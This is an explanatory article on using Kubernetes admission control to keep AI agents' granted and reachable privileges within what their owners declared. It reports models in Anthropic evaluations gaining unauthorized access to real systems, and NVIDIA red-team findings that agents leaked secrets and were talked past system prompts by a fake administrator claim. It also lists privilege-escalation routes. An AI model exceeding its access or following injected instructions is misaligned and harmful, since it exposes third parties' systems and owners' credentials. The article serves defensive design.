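# Admission control for AI agent deployments: keeping granted privileges within declared ones

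## How an agent gets its permissions on Kubernetes

Kubernetes is open-source software for running programs on a group of machines, called a cluster. Operators write a structured text description of what should run and send it to a central service, the API server. The cluster then starts the programs and restarts them when they fail. Programs can also call the API server, and with the right permissions they can list what else is running, read stored passwords, change configuration or start more programs.

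An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a shell or a web client. *Running Agents on Kubernetes with Agent Sandbox* (Kubernetes, 2026) describes agents as typically isolated, stateful, single-copy workloads that give the model a place to work. On a cluster, an agent acts with the permissions in its deployment specification, which is the set of objects someone submits to run it. These permissions can be broader than anyone intended. An agent's declared privilege is the set of permissions that its owner has stated and an approver has accepted. Its granted privilege is the set of permissions that the specification gives it directly. Admission control is the stage at which the API server can change or refuse an authorized write request before storing the object. At this stage, a cluster can compare the two kinds of privilege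 before the agent starts and refuse a specification that grants more than the declared privilege.

### Why excess permissions matter more for an agent

A conventional log-processing program may have permission to delete other programs but contain no code that deletes anything. The permission then goes unused unless an attacker finds a flaw in the program. If an agent has the same permission, deletion is one of the actions its model may select, depending on the text it receives. Some of that text comes from the user, but some may come from a web page, support ticket or log line written by a stranger. Planting instructions in such text is called prompt injection.

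The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that filtering can fully solve prompt injection. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025) argues that the usual defences try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none, and proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a system that an attacker can coerce into using its own authority for the attacker's benefit. On that view, the deputy's authority limits the damage an attacker can do. Attackers can also compromise fixed code, but they first need a bug to exploit.

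NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which assesses AI systems by attacking them, found the problem in working agents during six months of tests on everything from simple coding tools to always-on assistants. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the exploitable agents typically had no control over who could use them, tools that allowed arbitrary code execution, no limits on outbound network connections, and plain-text secrets within their reach. Missing access control was the most common failure. Several agents held individual people's credentials but answered any authorized user of the internal network, so the testers could misuse those credentials and often steal them. Network restrictions slowed the team down, but it still persuaded agents to print secrets in the chat window. The testers could get around system prompt instructions with pretexts as simple as claiming to be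 an administrator.

NVIDIA does not report how many agents it tested or what share failed, and most of the agents were connected to a chat service, so the findings are weak evidence of how often agents in general fail this way. They are also not specific to Kubernetes. A Kubernetes specification names the identity and secrets that an agent receives, but it has no field for who may chat with the agent.

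Excess access has also done harm outside a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. In six of them, a model reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to real systems, at three organizations in all. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that supplied the test environment had left the machines connected. The earliest incident dates to April, and neither company noticed the open connection until July. The two victims that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions either.

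Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of model alignment. This is the company's judgement of its own conduct, and it was still discussing an outside review with METR, an independent evaluator, when it published the statement. The incidents are relevant here because the configuration granted more access than people had declared. The excess was in network access rather than API permissions, and the statement does not mention Kubernetes. The measures that Anthropic says might have prevented the incidents include careful validation of every internet path before the evaluations began.

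### The objects that carry permissions

Kubernetes runs software in pods. A pod is one or more containers (programs packaged with the files they need) that run on the same machine and share a network address. Pods, like many other objects, belong to a namespace, a named division of the cluster that often corresponds to a team or an application.

Every pod also has an identity, its service account. Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* describes this as a non-human account that a workload can use to identify itself to the API server. Each service account is an object in one namespace. Kubernetes keeps no such object for human users by default and relies on an outside system to supply their names.

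A new service account can do next to nothing. Permissions usually come from role-based access control (RBAC), for which Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* describes four kinds of object:

- A Role lists permitted actions within one namespace.
- A ClusterRole is a similar list that belongs to no namespace, so it can also cover things that belong to the cluster as a whole, such as its machines.
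- A RoleBinding gives the permissions of a Role or a ClusterRole to named accounts, inside one namespace.
- A ClusterRoleBinding gives the permissions of a ClusterRole to named accounts across the whole cluster.

The specification below would run a small agent that reads the logs of failing programs in the namespace `support` and summarizes them.

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: ServiceAccount
metadata:
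  name: triage-agent
  namespace: support
---
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  name: read-logs
  namespace: support
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods", "pods/log"]
  verbs: ["get", "list"]
---
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: RoleBinding
metadata:
  name: triage-agent-reads-logs
  namespace: support
subjects:
- kind: ServiceAccount
  name: triage-agent
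  namespace: support
roleRef:
  apiGroup: rbac.authorization.k8s.io
  kind: Role
  name: read-logs
---
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: triage-agent
  namespace: support
spec:
  serviceAccountName: triage-agent
  containers:
  - name: agent
    image: registry.example.com/triage-agent:1.4
```

In each object, `apiVersion` and `kind` identify the type, and `metadata` holds the name and the namespace. The ServiceAccount needs nothing more.

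The Role has one rule. The empty string after `apiGroups` stands for the core part of the API, which includes pods. `resources` lists pods and their logs, and `verbs` allows the agent to fetch one of them or list them all. The rule does not allow the agent to change or delete a pod, or to read a Secret, the object in which Kubernetes stores passwords and keys.

In the RoleBinding, `subjects` lists who receives the permissions and `roleRef` identifies the role that defines them. The permissions apply in the RoleBinding's own namespace.

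The pod's `serviceAccountName` line attaches the identity to the program, and `image` names the packaged software to run. Kubernetes then places a short-lived token for `triage-agent` in the pod as a file and renews it automatically. Any process in the pod that can read the file can call the API server as `triage-agent`. If an agent doesn't need the Kubernetes API, setting `automountServiceAccountToken: false` keeps the token out of its pod, as Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* shows.

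Small edits can greatly change the agent's permissions. If `roleRef` pointed to the built-in ClusterRole `edit`, the agent could read the namespace's Secrets and alter most of its objects. A ClusterRole with the same rule as `read-logs`, bound by a ClusterRoleBinding, would let it read the logs in every namespace. If the pod's `serviceAccountName` were `deployer`, the agent would get all of that account's permissions, even though the Role and RoleBinding in the file had not changed. If the author left out `serviceAccountName`, Kubernetes would assign the namespace's `default` account, which has almost no permissions at first but gains any that people later bind to it.

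The file may not list every permission the agent has. According to the Kubernetes documentation, RBAC permissions only add up, and no rule can take one away. A service account therefore has the combined permissions of every role bound to it by name or through a group, and it automatically belongs to one group for its namespace and another for the entire cluster. An older binding outside the specification can widen the access of `triage-agent`.

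An agent can also get privileges through the fields of its pod, which RBAC Roles don't record. These fields can specify a privileged container, which gets most of the powers of the host machine, or mount part of the host's file system. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that users who can run privileged pods can use them to take over the machine and possibly gain further privileges.

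### A write request from client to storage

Suppose that Dana, a developer, submits the pod above with `kubectl`, the standard command-line client.

The API server first authenticates the user. According to the Kubernetes overview *Controlling Access to the Kubernetes API*, this step receives the entire HTTP request but typically examines only the headers or a client certificate. Successful authentication yields a username and, in many setups, a list of groups. If authentication fails, the API server rejects the request with status code 401.

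Authorization comes next. It reviews only the request attributes listed in Kubernetes' *Authorization*. For a request such as Dana's, the relevant ones are her username and groups, the verb (`create`), the resource (`pods`), the API group and the namespace (`support`). The API server passes these to one or more authorizers in turn, and the first to allow or deny the request decides the outcome. If none does either, the API server rejects the request with status code 403.

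The body of the pod is not on the list. Imagine that Dana submits two pods to `support`: the one above, and another that runs as `deployer` in a privileged container. Both requests consist of the same user, verb, resource and namespace, so authorization must treat them alike. It can decide whether Dana may create pods in `support`, and nothing finer than that. RBAC can restrict some requests to objects with particular names, but not the creation of a new pod, because the API server may not know the name yet. A name would be of little help in any case, since the danger is in the other fields. Kubernetes accordingly leaves rules that depend on specific fields to admission control. (For roles and bindings Kubernetes also has a built-in rule against granting permissions one lacks.)

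Mutating admission is the first stage that works on the object's contents, and it may change them. Built-in controllers run here, as do mutating webhooks, which are HTTP calls from the API server to outside software. These changes can directly affect privileges. *Kubernetes Admission Controllers*, from the documentation of the widely used policy engine Kyverno (software that the API server calls for an admission decision), shows a pod as written and as such an engine would receive it. The original names no service account or volumes, but the version that reaches the engine runs as the `default` service account and has a volume containing a token for that account. No pod would therefore ever break a policy rule against pods with no service account.

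The API server then validates the object against the definition of its type. This check catches malformed objects and forbidden changes, such as an attempt to point an existing binding at a different role. It does not assess whether an agent should have the role. The Kubernetes overview places the check after all admission control, but Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* places it between the mutating and validating stages. The latter account is more detailed and is the better guide for policy authors.

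Validating admission comes next and cannot change the object, so it is the natural place to enforce an admission policy, a rule that the API server either applies itself or delegates to an external policy engine. Kubernetes recommends a validating webhook for anyone who needs to be sure of seeing the object's final state, because another webhook may change an object after a mutating webhook has approved it. The policy can use the finished pod, the operation, Dana's identity and, for an update, the previous version of the object. According to the Kubernetes page on admission control, policies inside the API server run before external webhooks, and a single refusal anywhere in admission ends the request.

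If nothing refuses the pod, the API server writes it to the cluster's database. Kubernetes then picks a machine, and the software that manages that machine starts the containers.

By default, version 1.36 enables the components that run these policies and webhooks. But Kubernetes has no record of the privileges an agent's owner declared, so an operator has to supply both the declaration and the rule that compares granted privileges with it.

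### The requester and the agent

That request involved two identities. Dana is the requester, the user or service account that submits a specification, and the agent will run as `triage-agent`. In the message that the API server sends to a webhook, the `userInfo` field describes Dana, and the `object` field contains the pod, including `triage-agent`. Authorization checked only Dana's permissions, which matter when she submits the specification. The permissions of `triage-agent` matter for as long as the pod runs.

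Neither set of permissions limits the other. A cluster administrator can deploy an agent that has almost no permissions. Conversely, suppose Dana holds only the built-in `edit` role in `support`, which does not let her view or change roles. She can still run a pod as any service account in the namespace and use that account's permissions, including some she was never given herself. The Kubernetes documentation explains that permission to create workloads in a namespace implicitly grants the API access of every service account there. For this and similar reasons, it advises operators to treat boundaries within a namespace as weak and to put workloads that need different levels of trust in separate namespaces.

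An admission policy that checks only the requester's identity can't tell whether an agent's granted privileges exceed its declared ones. It might admit an administrator's specification even though a careless binding gives the agent too much access, or refuse a junior developer whose agent requests exactly the privileges its owner declared. The requester's identity is still useful, for instance in deciding who may deploy agents at all, but the comparison between declared and granted privileges has to start from the pod's service account, the roles bound to it and the pod's own fields.

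Administrators can query the two identities separately. The command `kubectl auth can-i` reports whether an account may take a given action. For Dana, the relevant query is whether she may create pods in `support`:

```
kubectl auth can-i create pods --namespace support --as dana
```

For the agent, one relevant query is whether it may list Secrets there:

```
kubectl auth can-i list secrets --namespace support \
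  --as system:serviceaccount:support:triage-agent
```

With the specification above and no other bindings, the second answer is no.

Once the pod is running, the agent uses its token to make its own requests to the API server, which authenticates and authorizes `triage-agent` as it would any other caller. Dana's permissions don't affect the result. Admission control doesn't apply to requests that only read objects, so if an agent has permission to list Secrets, no admission policy can stop it from listing them and seeing their contents. An operator who wants to use admission control to keep an agent away from Secrets has to reject either the binding that would grant the permission or the pod that would run under an account that already has it.

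## What counts as more privilege than declared

An admission policy that refuses specifications with too much privilege has to compare lists of permissions item by item. For RBAC, each item can be a triple of a verb, a resource and a namespace, such as (`get`, `pods`, `support`). The declared privilege is then a set of triples, D, and the granted privilege is another set, G. A third set, R, is the reachable privilege, which consists of G and everything the agent could obtain by using the privileges in G.

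The gate should enforce R ⊆ D, meaning that every permission in R is also in D. Because R contains all of G, this also guarantees G ⊆ D. Checking only G ⊆ D doesn't guarantee R ⊆ D, because a permission in G can be used to gain others that nobody declared.

### Counting the triage agent's permissions

Suppose the owner of `triage-agent` extends its job to cover events, the short records that Kubernetes writes when, for example, a container fails to start. The owner declares these rules for the namespace `support`:

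```yaml
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods", "events"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods/log"]
  verbs: ["get"]
```

The first rule combines three verbs with two resources, which makes six permissions. The second adds one, so D has 7.

Dana submits a Role with the same rules and one more, `create` on `pods`, perhaps because she copied it from an example. G now has 8. Anyone who can create a pod in a namespace can also choose its service account, and `support` contains another account, `deployer`, with 12 permissions that are not among the agent's 8. The agent could start a pod as `deployer`, running a program of its own choice, and use all 12. R therefore has 20. The new pod could also mount any Secret in `support`, which would expose the Secret's contents to the agent although no role gives it permission to read Secrets. (The count assumes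 that none of `deployer`'s permissions leads any further and that the cluster refuses privileged pods.)

A gate that checks only granted privilege would refuse Dana's Role, since `create` on `pods` is not in D. But it would report only that one excess permission, while a check of reachable privilege would report 13, plus the Secrets. A reviewer who sees only the one might let the agent have it and add it to the declaration. D then has 8 permissions, G ⊆ D holds, and the specification passes the gate. The 12 permissions of `deployer` are still undeclared, and only a check of reachable privilege would catch them.

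The consequences of pod creation depend on which accounts and Secrets are in the namespace. The declaration doesn't list them, and the approver may never have looked them up, so approving pod creation may not amount to approving its consequences. If it did, the weaker check would be enough, because in a given cluster a D that contains G lets the agent reach everything G does.

An agent that needs to create pods can still meet the stronger condition. The owner could move `triage-agent` to its own namespace, `triage`, keep the seven reading permissions in `support`, and allow pod creation only in `triage`. If `triage` contains no Secrets and no other account with permissions, R has 8 elements and the owner can declare all of them.

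### Permissions that lead to others

To compute R, a policy author starts with the permissions in G, adds any others they let the agent obtain, and repeats until nothing new appears. One round may not be enough because, as Kubernetes documents, a service account can hold permissions in another namespace. If `deployer` could create pods in a namespace called `billing`, the permissions of every account in `billing` would also belong in R.

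Pod creation is only one of the permissions that Kubernetes lists as escalation risks. Others include:

- `create` on `serviceaccounts/token`, which allows the holder to issue tokens for existing service accounts.
- `impersonate`, which allows the holder to act with another user's rights.
- `list` and `watch` on Secrets, which reveal their contents just as `get` does. Some Secrets contain service account tokens, and the built-in `view` role leaves Secrets out for that reason.
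- `create` on PersistentVolumes, which can expose a machine's own file system, including other containers' data and the credentials of system services.
- `get` on `nodes/proxy`, which allows command execution in every pod on the machines concerned and bypasses both admission control and audit logging. It looks like a read-only permission and isn't one.
- `patch` on a namespace, which allows changes to the labels that set its pod security level or affect its network rules.
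- Control over webhook configurations, which gives access to any object admitted to the cluster and, with mutating webhooks, the ability to change it.

The `bind` and `escalate` verbs also belong on the list, because they exempt their holder from Kubernetes' built-in escalation check.

Even a careful calculation of R gives only a lower limit. One reason is that operators, which are programs that extend Kubernetes by managing applications automatically, usually hold substantial permissions across namespaces. According to *Breaking the Bulkhead* (2025), reducing those permissions to the necessary ones doesn't remove the risk, because poor security practice inside the operator can still let others exploit the permissions that remain. An agent that is allowed to write the objects an operator acts on could therefore reach more than its RBAC rules grant. More simply, if a program prints a password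 in its log, the triage agent can read the password with permissions that its owner declared.

If the gate overestimates R, it refuses some acceptable specifications and someone has to explain them. But if it underestimates R, it admits an agent with undeclared privileges and nobody gets a warning. A gate that can't compute R in full could refuse every permission on the list above unless the owner has declared both the permission and what it leads to.

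### Testing one rule against another

A gate receives RBAC rules rather than ready-made triples. Kubernetes' *package validation* (2025) documents two functions for comparing them. `BreakdownRule` turns a rule into an equivalent list of smaller rules, each with at most one verb, one resource and one resource name. `Covers` takes two lists of rules, reports whether the first covers the second, and returns any rules in the second that the first doesn't cover. If the first list holds the declared rules and the second holds the granted rules, the returned list is the excess.

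Comparing rules without breaking them down can give the wrong answer. Suppose the declaration has one rule for `get` on pods and another for `list` on pods, while the Role has a single rule with both verbs. Neither declared rule alone covers the Role's rule, but together they do. After the breakdown, each part of the Role's rule matches a declared rule.

The breakdown also exposes excess permissions inside a compact rule. *Best practices for GKE RBAC*, Google Cloud's guide for its managed Kubernetes service, gives an example of two roles that cover Deployments and DaemonSets, two kinds of object that create pods. The first role has one rule for `get` on Deployments and another for `list` and `watch` on DaemonSets, for a total of three permissions. The second puts both resources and all three verbs in one rule. Every verb in a rule applies to every resource in it, so the second role has six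 permissions. If the owner declared the first role, the second exceeds it by `list` and `watch` on Deployments and `get` on DaemonSets.

#### Wildcards

An asterisk in a rule stands for everything in its field, including resource types and verbs that don't exist yet, so only a declared asterisk covers a granted one. A declaration that lists every verb in current use still doesn't cover a granted `*`, because a later version of an extension may add a verb.

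In RBAC, a subresource such as `pods/log` is a separate resource, so `pods` doesn't cover it, but `*` covers both. Kubernetes' *ResourceRule* also defines `*/foo` as the subresource `foo` of every resource in the given API groups, so `*/log` covers `pods/log` but not `pods`. For API groups, the empty string covers only the core group, and `*` covers all groups.

ResourceRule entries list the actions that an account is allowed to perform, but the list may be incomplete, according to the documentation. A gate that used this list as G could miss permissions, so starting from the roles and bindings is safer.

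#### Resource names

The optional field `resourceNames` restricts a rule to particular objects. If the field is empty, the rule applies to objects with any name. An ordinary subset test would treat a rule with no names as narrower than a rule with one name, because the empty set is a subset of every set, even though the rule with no names is wider. The gate therefore has to handle empty lists separately. A declared rule without names covers a granted rule with names, but a declared rule with names covers only a granted rule whose list is non-empty and contains no other names.

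A gate should treat `list` on one named ConfigMap as narrower than `list` on all ConfigMaps. The Kubernetes documentation says that a rule can grant `list` for a named resource, provided the client's request includes a selector for the same name. Google Cloud's guide says that a rule can't do this, but the Kubernetes documentation is the better authority because RBAC is part of Kubernetes.

#### Namespace and cluster scope

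The rule object defined in Kubernetes' *PolicyRule* contains neither the account that receives the permissions nor the namespace where they apply. Both come from the binding. A gate that compared only rules would find no difference between the triage agent's seven permissions in `support` and the same rules bound across the cluster. The gate therefore has to group the rules by scope before it calls a function such as `Covers`.

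A RoleBinding may be in a different namespace from the service account it names, so a gate that looked only at bindings in `support` could miss some of the agent's access. A ClusterRoleBinding covers every namespace and can also give access to things outside any namespace, such as nodes (the cluster's machines) and API paths like `/healthz`. The gate can leave rules for these out of G when they are bound through a RoleBinding, because they have no effect there.

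A cluster-wide declaration covers a grant in one namespace, but not the reverse. Even a declaration that names every existing namespace doesn't cover a ClusterRoleBinding, because the binding would also apply to any namespace created later. Roles can also change later. For instance, an aggregated ClusterRole may arrive with an empty list of rules that Kubernetes fills in from other roles.

### Privileges that no role records

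The subset condition also works for privileges outside RBAC if each one is represented as an element of the sets. For example, permission to mount the Secret `ticket-api-key` could be the triple (`mount`, `secret/ticket-api-key`, `support`). These privileges are hard to find because some are in the pod, some are elsewhere in the cluster, and some are outside it.

**Host access.** Privileged containers and mounts of the host's file system are obvious excess privileges, but smaller settings matter too. Linux divides the administrator's powers into units called capabilities, which a pod's `securityContext` field can add or drop. *KubeCap* (2026) points out that Kubernetes has no fixed default set. The container runtime, the software that starts the containers, determines the default, so a pod that doesn't set capabilities may have different powers on different clusters. A gate can prevent this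 by requiring each pod to drop all capabilities and add back only the declared ones.

A field can also grant more privilege than its documentation suggests. *KubeFence* (2025) describes CVE-2017-1002101, a flaw in Kubernetes versions before 1.9.4 that let someone who could submit a crafted pod use the `subPath` feature to reach sensitive directories on the host. No declaration would have listed `subPath` as host access. The remedy was to upgrade Kubernetes.

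The two stricter levels of the Kubernetes Pod Security Standards, Baseline and Restricted, set ready-made limits on pod fields. These limits are a useful minimum, but they don't depend on what an agent's owner declared, so a pod that meets Baseline may still have more privilege than its declaration allows.

**Mounted Secrets.** A pod can read a Secret mounted as a file even if its service account may not list Secrets, so the previous section's query about `triage-agent` would still return "no". The gate therefore also has to check which Secrets the pod itself names, including those in volumes, environment variables and image-pull settings. Kubernetes once offered a service account annotation to restrict this, `kubernetes.io/enforce-mountable-secrets`, but deprecated it in version 1.32 and recommends separate namespaces instead. The annotation also had a flaw in how it handled environment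 variables, CVE-2024-3177, and fixed versions were announced on the security mailing list oss-sec (2024).

Pods often need services from the cluster's cloud provider, such as file storage. On Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, EKS, an operator can use the annotation `eks.amazonaws.com/role-arn` to assign a cloud role to a service account. AWS's *Assign IAM roles to Kubernetes service accounts* explains that every pod using that account can then access whatever the role permits. One line in a ServiceAccount object can thus give an agent access to a company's stored files without changing its RBAC permissions.

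AWS still has to accept the account under the cloud role's trust policy, which usually names one namespace and one service account. In that case, pointing another account's annotation at the role has no effect. But the same AWS page shows how to admit every service account in a namespace, and then anyone who can annotate an account in that namespace can attach the role to it. A gate can compare the annotation with the declaration, but the annotation doesn't include the role's permissions, which are recorded in AWS.

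Other arrangements have no annotation to check. AWS's *Assign an IAM role to a Kubernetes service account* describes EKS Pod Identity, in which the operator links the account and the role through EKS. Google Cloud's *About Workload Identity Federation for GKE* describes grants that exist only in Google's access policies and may cover one service account, all pods in a namespace, or all pods in a cluster. The older way of linking to a Google service account does use an annotation, `iam.gke.io/gcp-service-account`, as DoiT, a cloud consultancy, shows. Google also treats workloads with the same namespace and account name as one identity across all clusters in a project. If a test cluster and a production cluster share a project, a grant meant for `triage-agent` in production also applies to a `triage-agent` in the test cluster's `support` namespace, unless a condition in the policy excludes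 it.

An agent may also obtain the cloud role of the machine it runs on. AWS's *IAM roles for service accounts* warns that, unless operators restrict access to the machine's metadata service, containers can get the machine's role and possibly the credentials of other pods on that machine. Pods that use the host's network always have access to that service, so on EKS, setting `hostNetwork: true` can give a pod cloud privileges as well as network ones.

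In the Anthropic incidents, the configuration allowed more network access than people had declared. Kubernetes can restrict a pod's connections through NetworkPolicy objects, which are separate from the pod and select it by its labels, so changing a label can change where an agent may connect. The gate has to work out which policies apply to the finished pod, and a firewall or proxy outside the cluster may widen or narrow the access those policies allow.

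A credential for an external tool, such as a token for a ticketing system, may allow its holder to read one queue or to delete every ticket. Kubernetes stores the same kind of string in both cases. The gate can check that the pod mounts only the declared token, but the ticketing system's administrator has to make sure that the token grants no more access than intended. A list of tools in an agent resource raises the same problem.

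### Where to keep the declaration

Kubernetes has no standard format for D. An illustrative declaration for the triage agent could look like this:

```yaml
namespace: support
serviceAccount: triage-agent
permissions:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods", "events"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods/log"]
  verbs: ["get"]
secrets: ["ticket-api-key"]
cloudRoles: []
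hostAccess: none
network: ["tickets.example.com"]
```

Who can edit the declaration matters more than its format. If the requester can widen the declared privileges, the gate only checks the request against a declaration the requester controls.

| Place | Who can edit it | Could the requester widen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation on the pod or service account | Anyone who may write that object | Yes, in the same request |
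| Separate object in the cluster | Accounts with write permission on that type of object | Only with that permission |
| Signed file | Anyone can change the text, but only holders of the key can sign it | Only with the key, or by reusing a wider file that is still valid |
| Entry in a service catalogue | Whoever the catalogue's own rules allow | Yes, if owners can change their entries without review |

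An annotation is the easiest place to declare privileges, but also the easiest to abuse. Dana could add `create` on `pods` to both her Role and the annotation, and the gate would find no excess. The gate would still catch mistakes, such as binding the wrong role. An annotation can also safely refer to a declaration stored elsewhere, as long as the gate checks that the declaration names this service account and namespace. Otherwise Dana could refer to a more powerful agent's declaration.

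A separate object lets the operator give approvers write access and requesters none. RBAC can undermine this in two ways. A role with a wildcard for resources includes new types, so some accounts may be able to edit declarations from the day the operator introduces them. Kubernetes also lets administrators use labels to add custom types to the built-in `edit` and `admin` roles. If someone adds declarations this way, anyone with `edit` in the namespace where they are stored can rewrite them. Keeping declarations in a namespace where requesters have no roles avoids the second problem, but a wildcard role granted across the cluster still applies there.

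A signature protects a file wherever it is stored, even if Dana submits the file herself. It proves that a key holder once approved the text, but not that the approval still stands, so either the file needs an expiry date or the gate needs a list of withdrawn declarations. The gate also needs a component to verify signatures.

A service catalogue, an organization's register of the software it runs, may already record each agent's owner, which makes it a convenient place for approval. But because it is outside the cluster, the gate must either query it during admission, with a rule for when it is unavailable, or use a copy that may be out of date.

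For a cluster with few agents, a separate object with restricted write access is probably best. Signed files make more sense when the same agent runs on many clusters, because each cluster can verify the approval without giving a remote approver write access.

### Manifests proposed for agents

Agent software increasingly comes with its own declaration, and some of these declarations could supply part of D. The most common form, found in agent skills, has little force so far. Agent skills are packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that their specification has an optional `allowed-tools` field but doesn't define how to enforce it, and that runtimes differ in whether they act on it. No field lists the files a skill reads or the network addresses it contacts. A user approves a skill once, at installation,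 and that approval still applies when the skill's content changes.

*Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) contrasts this with earlier permission systems, which blocked applications from using anything they hadn't requested. A skill can access far more than it lists. The study also cites an earlier count of 1,218 categorized skill listings, in which 127 harvested environment variables and 52 accessed credentials. On Kubernetes, pods often receive Secrets as environment variables, which any skill running in the pod may be able to read. Four proposals in the standard's repository would add fields for declaring things like environment access, credentials and required permissions.

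Several research designs do enforce a manifest. *AgentBound* (2025) attaches one to a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and outside tools. The manifest contains a short English description and a list of capabilities from a fixed vocabulary. If an agent tries to add a runtime permission that the manifest doesn't cover, the policy engine aborts the run. This is a subset check like the gate's, applied when the tool runs. *SkillGuard* (2026) adapts the manifest of Android apps to skills, with capabilities that don't depend on a particular agent's tool names. *AgenticOS* (2026) goes furthest by making the manifest the only source of an agent's capabilities and providing no interface for anything the manifest omits. The manifest's fields include readable inputs, writable outputs, permitted tools and a network boundary specified by domain and HTTP method.

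Other proposals deal with who may vouch for a declaration. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), a signer attests that a skill's side effects stay within its declared capabilities, and the runtime rejects a manifest that claims a higher verification level than its signer is allowed to attest. *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for communication between agents, uses signed credentials for skills and tools. It rejects a manifest that has expired, that its issuer has revoked, or that requires permissions beyond the agent's boundary. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) includes a signed manifest with scope and time limits, but only as an illustration, and warns against deploying it as it stands.

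*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies the subset idea between agents, so an agent that passes on part of a task should pass on only a strict subset of its own access. The paper also calls for checks on the combined effect of many individual grants, which is close to the reason for computing R instead of G. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) describes a file, `agent-permissions.json`, that a website publishes to tell visiting agents what they may do there. The file records what the site's operator wants, so it can't replace the owner's declaration.

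These designs describe tools, files, devices and web domains more than Kubernetes verbs and resources, so an operator could use them for the network and tool entries in D but would still have to write the RBAC part. Adoption is another obstacle. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems, then examined five commercial agents, which tended to offer AI-based guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) also finds that fine-grained permission control is uncommon in practice, and warns that users tire of approval requests and tend to grant too much.

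*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) raises a more basic doubt about declarations. Permissions fixed at installation assume that people know in advance what a program will need, but an agent often finds out which data it needs only while working on a request. This objection is weak for the triage agent, whose job is the same every day, but much stronger for a general assistant. The assistant's owner may declare broad access to avoid constant refusals, and a correctly working gate will then admit the assistant with that access.

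## The escalation check built into Kubernetes

Kubernetes has a built-in rule that stops anyone who writes a role or a binding from granting permissions they don't have themselves. The rule needs no setup. It checks the grant against the requester's own permissions rather than those the agent's owner declared, so it catches an agent with more privilege than declared only when the requester happens to lack the extra permissions.

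### How the API server applies the check

When someone submits a Role or a ClusterRole, ordinary authorization first determines whether they may write that type of object at all. The API server then applies the escalation check. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the requester passes in either of two cases:

- The requester already has every permission in the role, at the same scope. For a ClusterRole, this means having them across the whole cluster. For a Role, having them in the same namespace is enough.
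- The requester has the `escalate` verb on that type of role.

Otherwise, the API server forbids the request.

Bindings have a similar check. The requester must have every permission in the referenced role, at the scope of the binding, or have the `bind` verb on that role. Without `bind`, someone who can't list Secrets across the cluster can't create a ClusterRoleBinding to a role that allows it. Kubernetes' *escalation_check.go* (2016) shows that the API server looks for the `bind` verb in the binding's namespace, or at cluster level for a ClusterRoleBinding. An administrator can therefore let a developer bind a ClusterRole in only one namespace.

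Both checks apply to updates as well as new objects. Otherwise, a developer could create a harmless role, bind it, and add permissions to it later.

The same source file exempts one group, `system:masters`, from the check entirely, because the API server uses that group for its own internal connections. Administrators also need this exemption to set up a cluster, since the first user has to grant permissions they don't have yet. Kubernetes advises against adding users to the group, because its members bypass all RBAC checks and removing bindings doesn't take their access away.

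Kubernetes runs the check in the code that stores ClusterRoles (*package policybased*) rather than in an admission plugin, so changing the cluster's admission settings doesn't turn it off. It also works on clusters that use something other than RBAC to authorize requests.

### The verbs escalate, bind and impersonate

Someone who has `escalate` and can update roles can add any permission to a role they already hold. A gate should therefore treat `escalate` as equivalent to every permission at the scope where it is granted.

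The `bind` verb can be much narrower, because a rule can list the roles it applies to. The Kubernetes documentation gives the example of a user who may create RoleBindings in one namespace and may bind only `admin`, `edit` and `view` there. A platform team could use the same technique for agents. It would write a ClusterRole, here called `agent-log-reader`, with the triage agent's seven declared permissions, and give developers these rules in `support`:

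```yaml
rules:
- verbs: ["bind"]
  apiGroups: ["rbac.authorization.k8s.io"]
  resources: ["clusterroles"]
  resourceNames: ["agent-log-reader"]
- verbs: ["create"]
  apiGroups: ["rbac.authorization.k8s.io"]
  resources: ["rolebindings"]
```

A developer with only these permissions could give `agent-log-reader` to an agent in `support`, but could not bind a broader role or change what this one contains. The rules don't limit who receives the role, so the developer could bind it to the wrong service account. If the platform team left out `resourceNames`, the developer could bind any ClusterRole in the namespace, including `cluster-admin`, which would give the recipient full control of that namespace.

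A wildcard can grant `bind` and `escalate` by accident. Whalen (2022), in *Understanding role-based access control in Kubernetes*, points out that the `*` verb on ClusterRoles includes both verbs, and that they exempt the holder from the escalation check. The wildcard might therefore seem safe because of a check that doesn't apply to it.

The third verb, `impersonate`, lets its holder send requests as someone else. The earlier queries about Dana and `triage-agent` did this with `kubectl`'s `--as` option. According to Kubernetes' *User Impersonation*, the API server authenticates the real caller, confirms that the caller may impersonate the requested identity, substitutes that identity for the caller's own, and only then authorizes the request. The escalation check, like authorization, therefore uses the impersonated identity's permissions.

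An administrator can limit whom someone may impersonate, but the original `impersonate` verb can't limit what they do while impersonating. Permission to impersonate a service account can apply to a single namespace, yet the account may have permissions in others. A newer feature, constrained impersonation, requires one permission for the identity and another for each action, such as listing pods in `support`. *KEP-5284* (2025), the Kubernetes proposal for this feature, lists it as beta in version 1.36, with a stable release planned for 1.38. If the narrow permissions don't cover a request, the API server falls back to the old `impersonate` verb, so adding them to an account that still has `impersonate` restricts nothing.

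### Why a binding can't switch roles

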